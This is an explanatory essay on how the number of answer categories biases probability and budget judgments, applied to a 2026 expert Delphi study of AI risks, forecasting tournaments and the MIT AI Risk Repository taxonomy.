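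Suleymanov fitted the entropy model to the average answers, at first assuming that people's latent beliefs were the true probabilities. The best-fitting single λ was about 0.23 for the food court group and 0.69 for the students, so the students' answers were pulled much less towards equal shares. This agrees with the finding that knowledge reduces the bias, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

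The table gives the results for the students. The errors are root mean squared errors in percentage points, which measure the typical distance between the prediction and the average answer, with extra weight on large misses.

| Form (number of heads) | Error with λ = 0.69 | Error with the true probabilities | Error with equal shares | Best λ for this form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven categories: each number from 0 to 10 | 3.20 | 3.24 | 7.46 | 0.82 |
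| Five categories: 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 4.50 | 3.77 | 6.15 | 2.17 |
| Three categories: 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 4.06 | 5.87 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Yes/no questions about each number | 2.65 | 6.15 | 36.27 | 0.70 |

Overall, the model does better than the rational benchmark, which assumes a person reports the true probabilities (λ = 1). But nearly all of the improvement comes from the yes/no questions and the three-category form. With eleven categories the two perform almost equally well, and with five the model, with its fixed λ, does worse.

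The five-category answers were more uneven than the truth, which is the opposite of a pull towards equal shares. The best-fitting curve puts about 31% on exactly five heads, but the true probability is 25%. The linear mixture has the same problem, because any positive w makes the reports more even than the beliefs. With three categories, however, the students gave almost exactly a third to each, so λ = 0 fits almost perfectly.

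The students may instead have had mistaken beliefs about coins and reported them faithfully. Suleymanov tested this by estimating the latent beliefs that would best explain the yes/no answers. These beliefs were close to the true probabilities, but too high for exactly five heads and for the extreme results, two errors that earlier research had found. When λ could vary by form, using these beliefs in place of the true probabilities cut the error on the five-category form to 1.4 points and lowered its best λ from 2.17 to 1.39. On the three-category form, the best λ rose only from 0.05 to 0.09. Mistaken beliefs therefore explain part of the difference between the forms, but one fixed λ still cannot fit them all.

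Suleymanov addresses this by letting λ vary with the partition, because people may be confident about some events and unsure about others. A forecaster might be certain that a share index will end the year below 7,000 but have little idea whether it will end above or below 6,500. This version fits the coin data well, but Suleymanov acknowledges that it may be too flexible. It can even give a narrow event a higher probability than a broader event that contains it. More importantly for survey designers, they can't apply a λ estimated on one form to another unless something outside the model, such as people's stated confidence, determines how λ changes.

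### What might cause the pull

The formulas describe the distortion but don't identify its cause. Suleymanov interprets the entropy model as representing a wish to stay noncommittal. A pull towards equal shares has the same mathematics, so a good fit is not evidence about people's motives.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* suggests that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. If so, their answers should change with the number of categories, even when the added categories bring nothing new to mind, and should change less when people know more. Experiments have supported both predictions.

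Support theory attributes the pull to memory and attention. Unpacking reminds people of possibilities they overlooked, and Koehler and colleagues suggest it may also make the ones they already had in mind more salient. If memory is the cause, splitting a range of scores at an arbitrary number should have almost no effect, and reminding everyone of the full list beforehand should remove the difference between forms. Forgetting cannot explain the results of the wording experiments.

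But recall and attention explain one result better than equal shares do. In the study of college majors, the probabilities of the four majors summed to more when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was an unusual choice, such as French literature. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes a murder story with which Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern. As the story implicated each of the five suspects more strongly, the probabilities of guilt summed to more. In the linear mixture, five yes/no answers sum to 1 + 1.5w whatever the evidence. Readers who have learned more about the case should have a smaller w, so the sum should have fallen. Koehler and colleagues suggest that when the case against one suspect is strong, people are less inclined to consider the case against each of the others.

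A third explanation does without any bias in reasoning. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered episodes, and that they misread each episode with a small probability d. Suppose someone remembers 100 episodes, 10 of which contain the event, and d is 0.15. On average the person correctly counts 8.5 of the 10 and wrongly counts 13.5 of the other 90, for an estimate of 22%. In general:

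average report = P + d − 2dP

where P is the probability that the person would report without noise. Random errors push low estimates up because there are more episodes without the event to misread. The same formula implies that if people judge n parts of an event separately, their total exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1) × d, which is subadditivity.

The 22% matches the mixture's figure because the two formulas are identical for a yes/no question when w = 2d, so yes/no answers cannot distinguish them. Costello and Watts's main evidence does not distinguish them either. They added people's estimates for two events A and B, then subtracted the estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". Probability theory requires a result of zero, and the average was very close to zero even though the separate estimates were biased. They argue that biases from rules of thumb would be unlikely to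 cancel so closely. However, the linear mixture implies the same cancellation, since it adds w/2 to each of the four estimates.

The noise model differs from the others in that its formula does not include the number of categories. The accident should therefore get 22% on any form where people are asked about it in the same way. Two wordings of one question should also get the same average answer, which the wording experiments contradict. Noise could still produce some partition dependence on a printed list if people judge each category separately and then scale their answers down to total 100%. In the five-category example, the accident would end up at 22/145, or 15%.

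Two results suggest that people don't move towards equal shares mainly to stay noncommittal, though neither rules out a smaller role for caution. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the effect persisted when people gave lower and upper probabilities, which offer a better way to express doubt. The effect also persisted in the laboratory markets, where staying noncommittal cost money.

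All of these formulas imply that the probabilities people give for an event and for its opposite, each from a yes/no question, add up to 100% on average. This prediction sometimes fails. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% and concluded that people process the event in the question differently from its alternative.

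### Whether following the list is a mistake

A sensible respondent may treat the form author's choice of categories as evidence, so there is a serious case that the effect often does not distort the respondent's beliefs, contrary to the explanations so far. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020) reports an argument by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that dividing options into groups can convey information about how popular or suitable the groups are. If a form lists "AI-assisted fraud" separately, a respondent may infer that its author considered fraud common enough to warrant its own category.

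Suppose the expert with the 10% belief thinks there is a 30% chance that the form's author knew the subject well and drew five equally likely categories, and a 70% chance that the author drew them for reasons unrelated to likelihood. In the first case the right answer is 20%, and in the second it is the expert's own 10%. The weighted average is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%, the same figure the linear mixture gives. An analyst who sees 13% therefore cannot tell whether the expert failed to adjust or made a reasonable inference.

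This account also explains why knowledge weakens the effect. People with good evidence of their own have less to learn from the form's author, and someone who is sure that one category is much more likely than the rest has reason to doubt that the author was aiming for equal shares. Under this account, people can show the effect and still be coherent. The rule that an event must keep the same probability under every partition applies to one person with one body of evidence. Two people who see different forms have received different evidence, so they can reasonably disagree.

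Halpern and Koller make a more abstract argument in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. They consider a reasoner who knows nothing about an object and wants the probability that it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only property in the reasoner's language, treating the possibilities equally gives 1/2. If the language instead has the separate properties red, blue and green, any of which makes the object colourful, there are eight combinations, only one of which has no colour, so the answer is 7/8. Halpern and Koller prove that, for factual information of this sort, a method that gives the same answer in both languages can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows by strict logic, which here is only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. Any stronger conclusion requires some dependence on how the problem is described, and they take this as support for the view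 that a choice of language carries a great deal of information.

The proof concerns reasoners who must get from partial information to a probability, so it does less to justify survey respondents' answers than it may seem to. An expert who already has a latent belief of 10% doesn't need a rule for coping with ignorance, and should keep to that 10% without some reason to think that the form is informative. The inference account must therefore rest on what respondents believe about the form's author, and those beliefs can be wrong. Authors often choose categories because they are easy to read, match an earlier survey or follow a legal definition. A respondent who treats such a list as a forecast is reasoning sensibly from a false premise, and the published number will still be inaccurate.

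Some existing results also fit the account badly. The Berkeley students gave almost equal shares to three unequal categories of results from a fair coin, even though the choice of categories carries no information about the coin. This evidence is not decisive, because a student who could not work out the odds might still have taken the categories as a hint. A yes/no question about a rare disaster also seems to give respondents little reason to move towards 50%. They might infer that the question's author takes the disaster seriously, but hardly that the author considers it as likely as not. If reasonable inference were the full explanation, yes/no questions should therefore inflate the estimated probabilities of rare events much less than the linear mixture implies.

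The cleanest test would use a list that respondents know carries no information. Each respondent could press a button that draws one of several partitions at random, with all of the alternatives on view, so that the chosen list is no evidence of what its author believes. If the answers still followed the number of categories, reasonable inference could not be the reason. If they stopped doing so, that would be evidence against insufficient adjustment. Respondents might overlook or disbelieve the explanation that the list was drawn at random, so the researchers would also need to ask them what they thought it implied. A second experiment could use a single list and randomly attribute it to a specialist or to a program that picks cut-off points blindly. Only the inference account predicts a stronger effect when the list is attributed to the specialist.

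Showing everyone all of the partitions beforehand would also remind them of the same possibilities, so if the effect disappeared, better recall might be the reason. Another group should see all of the partitions but be told that a specialist chose the one they are using. If the effect returned in that group, better recall could not explain why it disappeared in the other group. A separate test for noise is to ask respondents the same questions twice, some time apart. In Costello and Watts's model, more noise (a larger d) makes answers both more variable and more biased, so the people whose two answers differ most should also show the largest distortion.

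## An expert study of AI risks that used five severity levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause within five years. In the most quoted result, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts answered on a form with five printed severity levels, so the laboratory results give reason to expect some partition dependence in these figures. The study could not measure it because every expert saw the same levels.

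### How the experts answered

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts chose the risks they knew about and rated only those, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

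MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years. Experts divided 100 points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, without extra measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

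With five levels, the ignorance prior is 20% per level. (The 24 risks do not affect this number, because experts rated each risk separately and its points had to add up only within that risk.)

The question can be read in two ways. Minor harm and catastrophic harm can both occur within five years, so the levels exclude one another only if they describe the worst harm that a risk will cause. The instructions supported this reading, since they told experts to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible. But one expert, writing about the loss of human agency, expected "frequent minor harms, with occasional substantial/severe cases", which sounds more like an estimate of how common each level would be. An expert who foresees a thousand minor incidents and one severe one should put all 100 points on "severe" if the points describe the worst harm, but nearly all of them on "minor"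 if they describe how common each level is.

### What counted as a catastrophe

A rubric defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
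| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

A risk qualified for a severity level if it met the threshold for any one kind of harm. It could count as catastrophic, for example, for killing more than a million people or for costing more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The ratio of money to casualties also differs between levels. The top of the "substantial" level pairs 99 casualties with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million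 per casualty. The threshold for catastrophe pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. By the standard of the lower level, the financial threshold for catastrophe is therefore about ten times too low.

The researchers originally set the threshold for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion. They piloted the form with six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they completed it and thought this threshold was too low. Some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. However, they left the "severe" level ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion did not fit any level. They considered adding a sixth level but decided that it would make the form more demanding without improving precision enough.

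One expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The financial levels do not cover that range, so they are not strictly a partition, and two experts who both expected a $50 billion loss could have put their points in different levels.

Other comments show that experts interpreted "catastrophic" differently. According to comments on fraud and cyberattacks, current losses already exceed the threshold of $20 billion a year, a figure presumably reached by spreading $100 billion over five years. An expert who counts this way can expect a catastrophe even if nothing changes. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, that would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. A third asked whether the form meant total harm or the extra harm compared with a world without AI.

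Part of the trouble comes from the rubric's sources. The researchers adapted it from *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that left the severity of harms to a future version, and from a severity scale by Simon Mylius. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes using a scale of this kind to grade reported incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a related five-level scale, rates individual incidents and misses harms that build up across many events.

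All five levels are realistic for a single incident, but the Delphi study covered all the harm a risk might cause worldwide over five years. For many risks, this nearly rules out the two lowest levels, which require that nobody dies and that losses stay below $1 million. One expert gave those two levels 0.1% for disinformation, reasoning that AI-assisted operations in the war in Ukraine had already killed people. An expert who reasons this way has only three levels left. With no further knowledge, splitting the probability equally among those three gives catastrophe 33%, instead of the 20% it would get from an equal split among five.

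### The panel's estimates

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, scored from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* weights each level's number by the probability experts gave that level, so equal probabilities for all five levels would produce a score of exactly 3.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
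| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Mitigations lowered the severity score of every risk, typically by 0.44 points, but five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk had less than a 5% chance.

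MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding these probabilities, because the risks overlap and may interact. It also quotes Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, who compares the results with nuclear power and aviation, where a 10% risk of catastrophe would be intolerable. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* calls the finding about 18 of 24 risks "precise".

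The paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks and notes that small changes to the rubric could move some of them across it. Sampling error could do the same. False information is one of the five most severe risks, but its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it is not clearly above 10%.

### How much equal spreading could explain

The linear mixture can roughly illustrate how far equal spreading might have shifted these figures, but it does not correct them. The illustration assumes that every expert put the same weight, w, on the equal share of 20%, for every risk and in both scenarios.

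The panel's answers limit how large w can be. Even if the latent belief is zero, the equal share adds w × 20% to the reported probability. If we take 5% as the lowest average for catastrophe, w can be at most 25%, since 25% of 20% is 5%.

The table shows the latent beliefs inferred from the reported figures. The last column is based on the entropy model with λ = 0.5 and the assumption that experts divided the points they didn't give to catastrophe equally among the other four levels.

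| Reported chance of catastrophe | Mixture, w = 10% | Mixture, w = 20% | Mixture, w = 25% | Entropy model, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (lowest, with mitigations) | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 10% (the reference level) | 8.9% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 12% (dangerous capabilities, with mitigations) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| 12.8% (false information) | 12.0% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | 21.7% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 23.1% |

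Low figures are affected far more than high ones. If w were 20%, a reported 5% would be four times the latent belief of 1.3%, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities would hardly change.

The figure of 21.5% is stable because it is already close to the equal share. A panel that knew nothing would also report about 20%, so the stability is limited reassurance. The severity score of 3.49 is better evidence that the experts had a view, because spreading points equally would have produced 3. For risks that score close to 3, though, the experts might have spread their points equally or might all have been certain of substantial harm.

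The count of 18 risks is less robust than the top estimates. With a w of 20%, experts who privately believed 10% would report 12%, so any risk with an average between 10% and 12% would drop below the reference level. The five risks in the earlier table would stay above it, as would AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%). The result for mitigations would change more. The five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations all had averages of 11% or 12%, which correspond to latent beliefs of about 9% to 10%, so none would clearly exceed 10%.

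Equal spreading would also hide part of the benefit of mitigations, because it pulls the answers for both scenarios towards 20%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points. If w were 20%, latent beliefs would have fallen by about 12 points.

The 25% limit depends on the linear mixture. In the entropy model, a belief just above zero can produce a report of several per cent, so a lowest average of 5% rules out very little. Suleymanov's best-fitting λ for the food court customers in the coin-flip experiment was about 0.23. With that value, a reported 5% would correspond to a latent belief of only 0.03%, although there is no particular reason to think that AI experts resemble those customers.

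### Did every expert lean on equal shares?

The assumption of one common weight is almost certainly wrong. If w were 20% for everyone, every expert would have given every level at least 4%. But one expert on discrimination gave 70% to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and nothing to the other three levels, so that person's w must be zero in the linear mixture. The expert who gave 0.1% to the lowest levels for disinformation can have had a w of at most 0.5%.

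Any pull towards equal shares must therefore have come from other panel members, perhaps a minority who put 20 points on every level. The published comments do not show how common such answers were, because the researchers chose the comments partly for clarity and variety.

Experts seem most likely to have spread their points equally across the five levels when rating "AI welfare", the risk concerning the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The rubric had no column for harm to AI systems, and several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of the risk. One was more than 99.999% sure that the risk as described was nothing. Yet the average chance of catastrophe was at least 5%, even with mitigations. If 12 of the 48 raters put 20 points on each level, the average would be 5% even if the other 36 gave catastrophe zero. A few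 seriously worried experts could produce the same average, so equal spreading remains a guess.

If the weight varies between risks, it can also change their ranking. A common weight brings the estimates closer together but leaves their order unchanged. If experts privately gave two risks the same 2% chance of catastrophe but knew much less about one of them, w might be 25% for that risk and 5% for the other. They would then report 6.5% and 2.9%. The poorly understood risk would look more than twice as dangerous only because the experts knew less about it. This could matter for a study meant to set priorities, especially as different experts rated different risks.

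Rounding could produce a similar pattern. People often answer in multiples of five, and someone who believes 2% may write 5% to avoid writing zero. One expert noticed that the panel's answers on overreliance differed by about five percentage points between the two scenarios, and asked how much of this shift came from a preference for round numbers.

The researchers' data are public on the Open Science Framework, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* shows how the panel's answers were spread over the five levels for each risk. With the individual answers, an analyst could count how many experts put exactly 20 points on every level, and check whether they did so more often for the risks with the least evidence. The lowest average at any severity level would also tighten the limit on w. If some risk had an average of 2% for "negligible", for example, a common w could not exceed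 10%. But no analysis of these data can show what the experts would have answered on another form. An expert who put 20 points on each level may have had no idea, or may have considered the five levels equally likely.

### Why forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures

If the severity scale were the main reason for the high estimates, questions without it should not have produced very different answers. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%.

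The tournament questions were yes/no, so the equal share was 50%. Other things being equal, partition dependence should therefore have made the tournament figures higher than the Delphi figures. If the equal share had a weight w of 20%, the linear mixture could not produce an answer below 10%. An answer of 0.35% is possible only if w is 0.7% or less. Either the equal share barely influenced the tournament forecasters, or the linear mixture poorly describes how people answer questions about rare disasters.

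Correcting the Delphi figures does not remove the gap either. With a w of 20%, the lowest figure falls from 5% to 1.3%, which is still almost four times the top of the tournament range. The estimate for dangerous capabilities is still more than 60 times as high.

Differing definitions of catastrophe probably explain much of the gap. The main tournament required about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi rubric required one million, or $100 billion in losses, or one of several social and political disasters. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would have counted only in the Delphi study, as would a few years of costly fraud, on some experts' reading of the rubric. The Delphi figures could therefore be far higher even if both groups held identical beliefs.

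Timing may also matter. The organisers' post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Delphi experts answered three years later, after AI systems had become much more capable, so they had good reason to think differently about the following five years.

Another difference is that the tournament's organisers reported the median forecaster's answers, while Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' answers. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the average is 5.9%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the probability of the extreme outcomes, and one gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A few answers like that can raise an average considerably, even if the form had no effect on what the experts answered.

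The choice of people can also affect estimates. The tournament included specialists in the risks concerned and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. Both groups answered the same questions, so the categories cannot explain why they differed. A follow-up project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it.

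The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists who rated only the risks closest to their own work. Of the 826 people the researchers invited through their database and colleagues' referrals, 163 completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most experts, and that their panel had no track record in forecasting. The superforecasters could still be wrong, since a good record on short-range questions may not carry over to catastrophes that have never happened.

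The paper also argues that its estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. It cites a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This question is weak support because its threshold for deaths is one-thousandth of the rubric's and its threshold for losses is twice as high.

### What a split-ballot test would show

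In a split-ballot version of the study, everyone could first read the same full rubric, including its definitions, numbers and examples. Only the answer boxes would differ between groups. One group would divide 100 points between "catastrophic" and "anything less". Another would use the original five levels, and a third would use nine, with each level below "catastrophic" divided in two.

Experts who ignored the boxes would give catastrophe the same probability on all three forms. With a latent belief of 5% and a w of 20%, the linear mixture predicts 14% on the two-box form, 8% on the original and about 6% on the nine-box form. Splitting "catastrophic" itself into two levels, for example at 100 million deaths, should raise its total from 8% to about 11%.

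Such a test would need a large panel. The answers of the 120 experts who rated dangerous capabilities varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, judging by the interval around their average. At that level of variation, researchers would need about 180 people per form for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two-box and nine-box forms, and more than 1,500 per form to detect the effect of splitting "catastrophic". They would need fewer people for risks on which experts agree more, and they could also pool the answers for several risks. But adding a second form to a study of 272 people would probably give an inconclusive result unless the forms differed greatly.

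The groups would also have to stay separate in later rounds. Experts in a Delphi study see how everyone else answered, so those using one form would learn, and might copy, the answers given on another.

The same study could randomly assign half of the experts a financial threshold of $10 billion for "catastrophic" and the other half a threshold of $100 billion, with the "severe" level ending where "catastrophic" begins. The two groups would be judging different events, so this would not test partition dependence. A loss of more than $10 billion is more likely than a loss of more than $100 billion, so the first group should report higher probabilities for the "catastrophic" level on risks where financial loss matters. If the two groups gave similar answers, it would suggest that experts were responding to the word "catastrophic", or to its place at the end of the list, and paying little attention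 to the definition.

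## How a risk taxonomy shapes priorities

The 24 risks in the Delphi study come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The number of risks on the list did not affect the equal share in the severity ratings, but it matters when people divide a fixed amount of money or time among the risks.

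Suppose a foundation's panel gives every item on its list the same share of a budget. The table shows each domain's share if the list contains the seven domains and if it contains the 24 subdomains instead.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share with seven domains listed | Share with 24 subdomains listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 12.5% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 14% | 8% |
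| Misinformation | 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 14% | 12.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 14% | 25% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 14% | 25% |

AI system safety gets the same share as privacy and security on the list of seven domains, but three times as much on the list of 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest uses for both lists, with the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and the domains as a structure for audits. They also recommend that organisations use the taxonomy to inform how they allocate resources.

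### Experiments on dividing money

Experiments suggest that many people divide a budget almost equally among the options listed, though few panels would divide it exactly equally. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked people to divide hypothetical donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) give the results in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*. When the form listed the five funds separately, the international fund received 21% on average, compared with 20% under equal division. When the form grouped the four local funds under one heading, the international fund received 55%, compared with 50% under equal division.

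In another of the 2005 studies, graduate students divided a university's financial aid budget among six ranges of family income. One form had five ranges up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other had one range up to $75,000 and five above it. Although the researchers told the students that the ranges were arbitrary, the students gave families earning $75,000 or less 95.9% of the money on the first form and 47.7% on the second.

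Xing and colleagues repeated this study with 121 people at Wesleyan University, most of them students. The university had recently stopped ignoring applicants' finances in admissions, which led to protests. The researchers therefore thought strong opinions might weaken the effect. The results were almost the same as before, at 94.7% and 49.4%. Students who received aid gave somewhat more to poorer families, but the researchers found no evidence that the ranges influenced them less.

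The linear mixture of equal shares and private preferences cannot explain a gap this large. The equal share for poorer families fell from 5/6 to 1/6, so a gap of 45 points requires a weight of 0.68 on equal shares. With that weight, people would have needed a private preference for giving poorer families 119% of the money, which is impossible. The average answers suggest that people instead started with the neediest group and gave less to each group after it. On both forms, the poorest range received the most (33% or 49%) and each richer range received less than the one before. Someone who allocates money this way will give different totals on the two forms without considering equal shares. If a panel ranks AI risks and gives less money to each successive one, its totals would also depend on how the list divides the risks.

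In a second experiment, 98 people saw both sets of ranges and used one or the other depending on whether their student number was odd or even. They still showed clear partition dependence. Since they knew their student number had determined their list, they had little reason to think the list reflected its author's knowledge. Reasonable inference from the categories is therefore unlikely to explain this result, though it may still play a part in probability judgments.

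Partition dependence does not appear in every kind of choice. Fox and colleagues also reported that people choosing several candies spread their choices across the bowls that held them. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tested this in three experiments with 300 participants. Even when they followed the original method closely, they found no such effect in adults. They conclude that this task does not reliably produce partition dependence, but do not dispute the effect in general.

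More recently, in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, Bogard, West and Fox (2026) asked 165 Americans how much of the country's wealth each of five groups should ideally hold. When the groups were equal fifths of the population, people gave the richest fifth 27%. When the form divided that fifth into three groups and the rest of the population into two, they gave it 48% in total. Accurate background figures did not remove the effect. In another experiment, people first saw how much wealth the richer and poorer halves actually held, but they still gave the richer half a larger ideal share when the form divided it into five groups (73%) than into two (66%).

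Bogard and colleagues found that grouping had no significant effect on people's judgments of fairness when they saw the average wealth per percentile instead of each group's total. This correction works because each percentile contains the same number of people. AI risks have no comparable unit, so a panel cannot calculate "funding per unit of risk" for each subdomain.

Experts may be less susceptible, but the evidence is limited. In a study of wine choices, Fox and colleagues found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience, measured by how much wine they bought. Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) includes a review of a plan to repeat that study, in which Leonardo Cohen doubts that buying more bottles makes someone an expert and objects that the original analysis left out some participants. Professional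 training does not guarantee immunity. Xing and colleagues describe a study in which primary care providers were less likely to choose aggressive treatments when the menu grouped those treatments together.

None of these experiments involved AI risks, so their results only suggest how a panel judging AI risks might behave. Suppose a panel privately wanted to give AI system safety 20% of a budget and put a weight of 0.5 on equal shares. Under the linear mixture, it would give 17% if shown the seven domains and 22.5% if shown the 24 subdomains.

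### Where the 24 entries came from

The researchers did not design the subdomains to be roughly equal in importance, which would have made equal division a sensible starting point. They began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and 20 subcategories. They sorted a sample of risks from their database into it, looked for themes among those that did not fit, and revised the categories. They repeated this until every relevant risk fit into a category.

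The table shows how two domains fared along the way. Percentages are the shares each would get from equal division among the subcategories.

| Version | Total subcategories | AI system safety | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy | 20 | none (0%) | 4 (20%) |
| Second version | 24 | 5 (21%) | 2 (8%) |
| Third version | 22 | 4 (18%) | 2 (9%) |
| After the split of "misalignment" | 23 | 5 (22%) | 2 (9%) |
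| After the addition of "multi-agent risks" | 24 | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |

The researchers added the AI system safety domain because technical failures and safety problems were among the most common risks that did not fit Weidinger's categories. Some later changes only reorganised the taxonomy. For instance, the second version listed lethal autonomous weapons as a separate entry under AI system safety, but the final version mentions them in the description of "weapons and cyberattacks", under malicious use.

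The number of entries in a domain therefore reflects how many distinct themes the researchers found in the literature, not how much attention each theme receives. Only 3% of the frameworks discuss the welfare of AI systems and 7% discuss multi-agent risks (those that arise when AI systems interact), yet each has its own entry. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, so six entries in a domain are not evidence of greater danger.

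### The experts' greatest concerns

For one question in the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues did have experts choose from the whole list of 24 risks, selecting up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. If every expert picked three at random, each risk would be chosen by 12.5% of them on average. This is also the highest possible average across the list, because experts could choose fewer than three.

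Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). At most 272 people answered, so each figure has a margin of error of about five points. All five risks were clearly above the chance level, but their order is uncertain.

Overreliance on AI came 8th on this question but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's specialism may have seemed especially salient, or that experts were worried about harms that the severity rubric missed. The second explanation is plausible because the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which none of the rubric's ten kinds of harm directly covers. The groups answering the two questions also differed, since only experts who knew about overreliance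 rated its severity.

Splitting a risk into two entries gives it more chances of being selected in this kind of question. An expert choosing three entries at random has a 12.5% chance of picking any particular one, but a 24% chance of picking at least one of two particular entries. But splitting can also divide the votes of people who share a concern, so that neither entry ranks as high as a combined one would.

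Combining disinformation and loss of consensus reality into one entry could have changed the ranking. Both cover false or manipulative content that damages politics, although the repository puts them in different domains. If everyone who chose either had chosen the combined entry, its share would have been between 22.1% and 43.7%. It would have overtaken weapons and cyberattacks unless more than three quarters of the experts who chose disinformation also chose loss of consensus reality. The individual answers would show how many did.

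This arithmetic holds even if the experts' choices were unbiased. It is harder to say whether the grouping also influenced which risks they preferred, because selecting three items is at least as much like choosing candies as it is like dividing a budget.

### Entries that overlap or do not fit

"Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" also overlap substantially. The researchers split dangerous capabilities from "misalignment" to separate what an AI system can do from whether it acts against people's intentions. According to Saeri and colleagues, harm belongs under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also result from misalignment or an accident. They acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to both.

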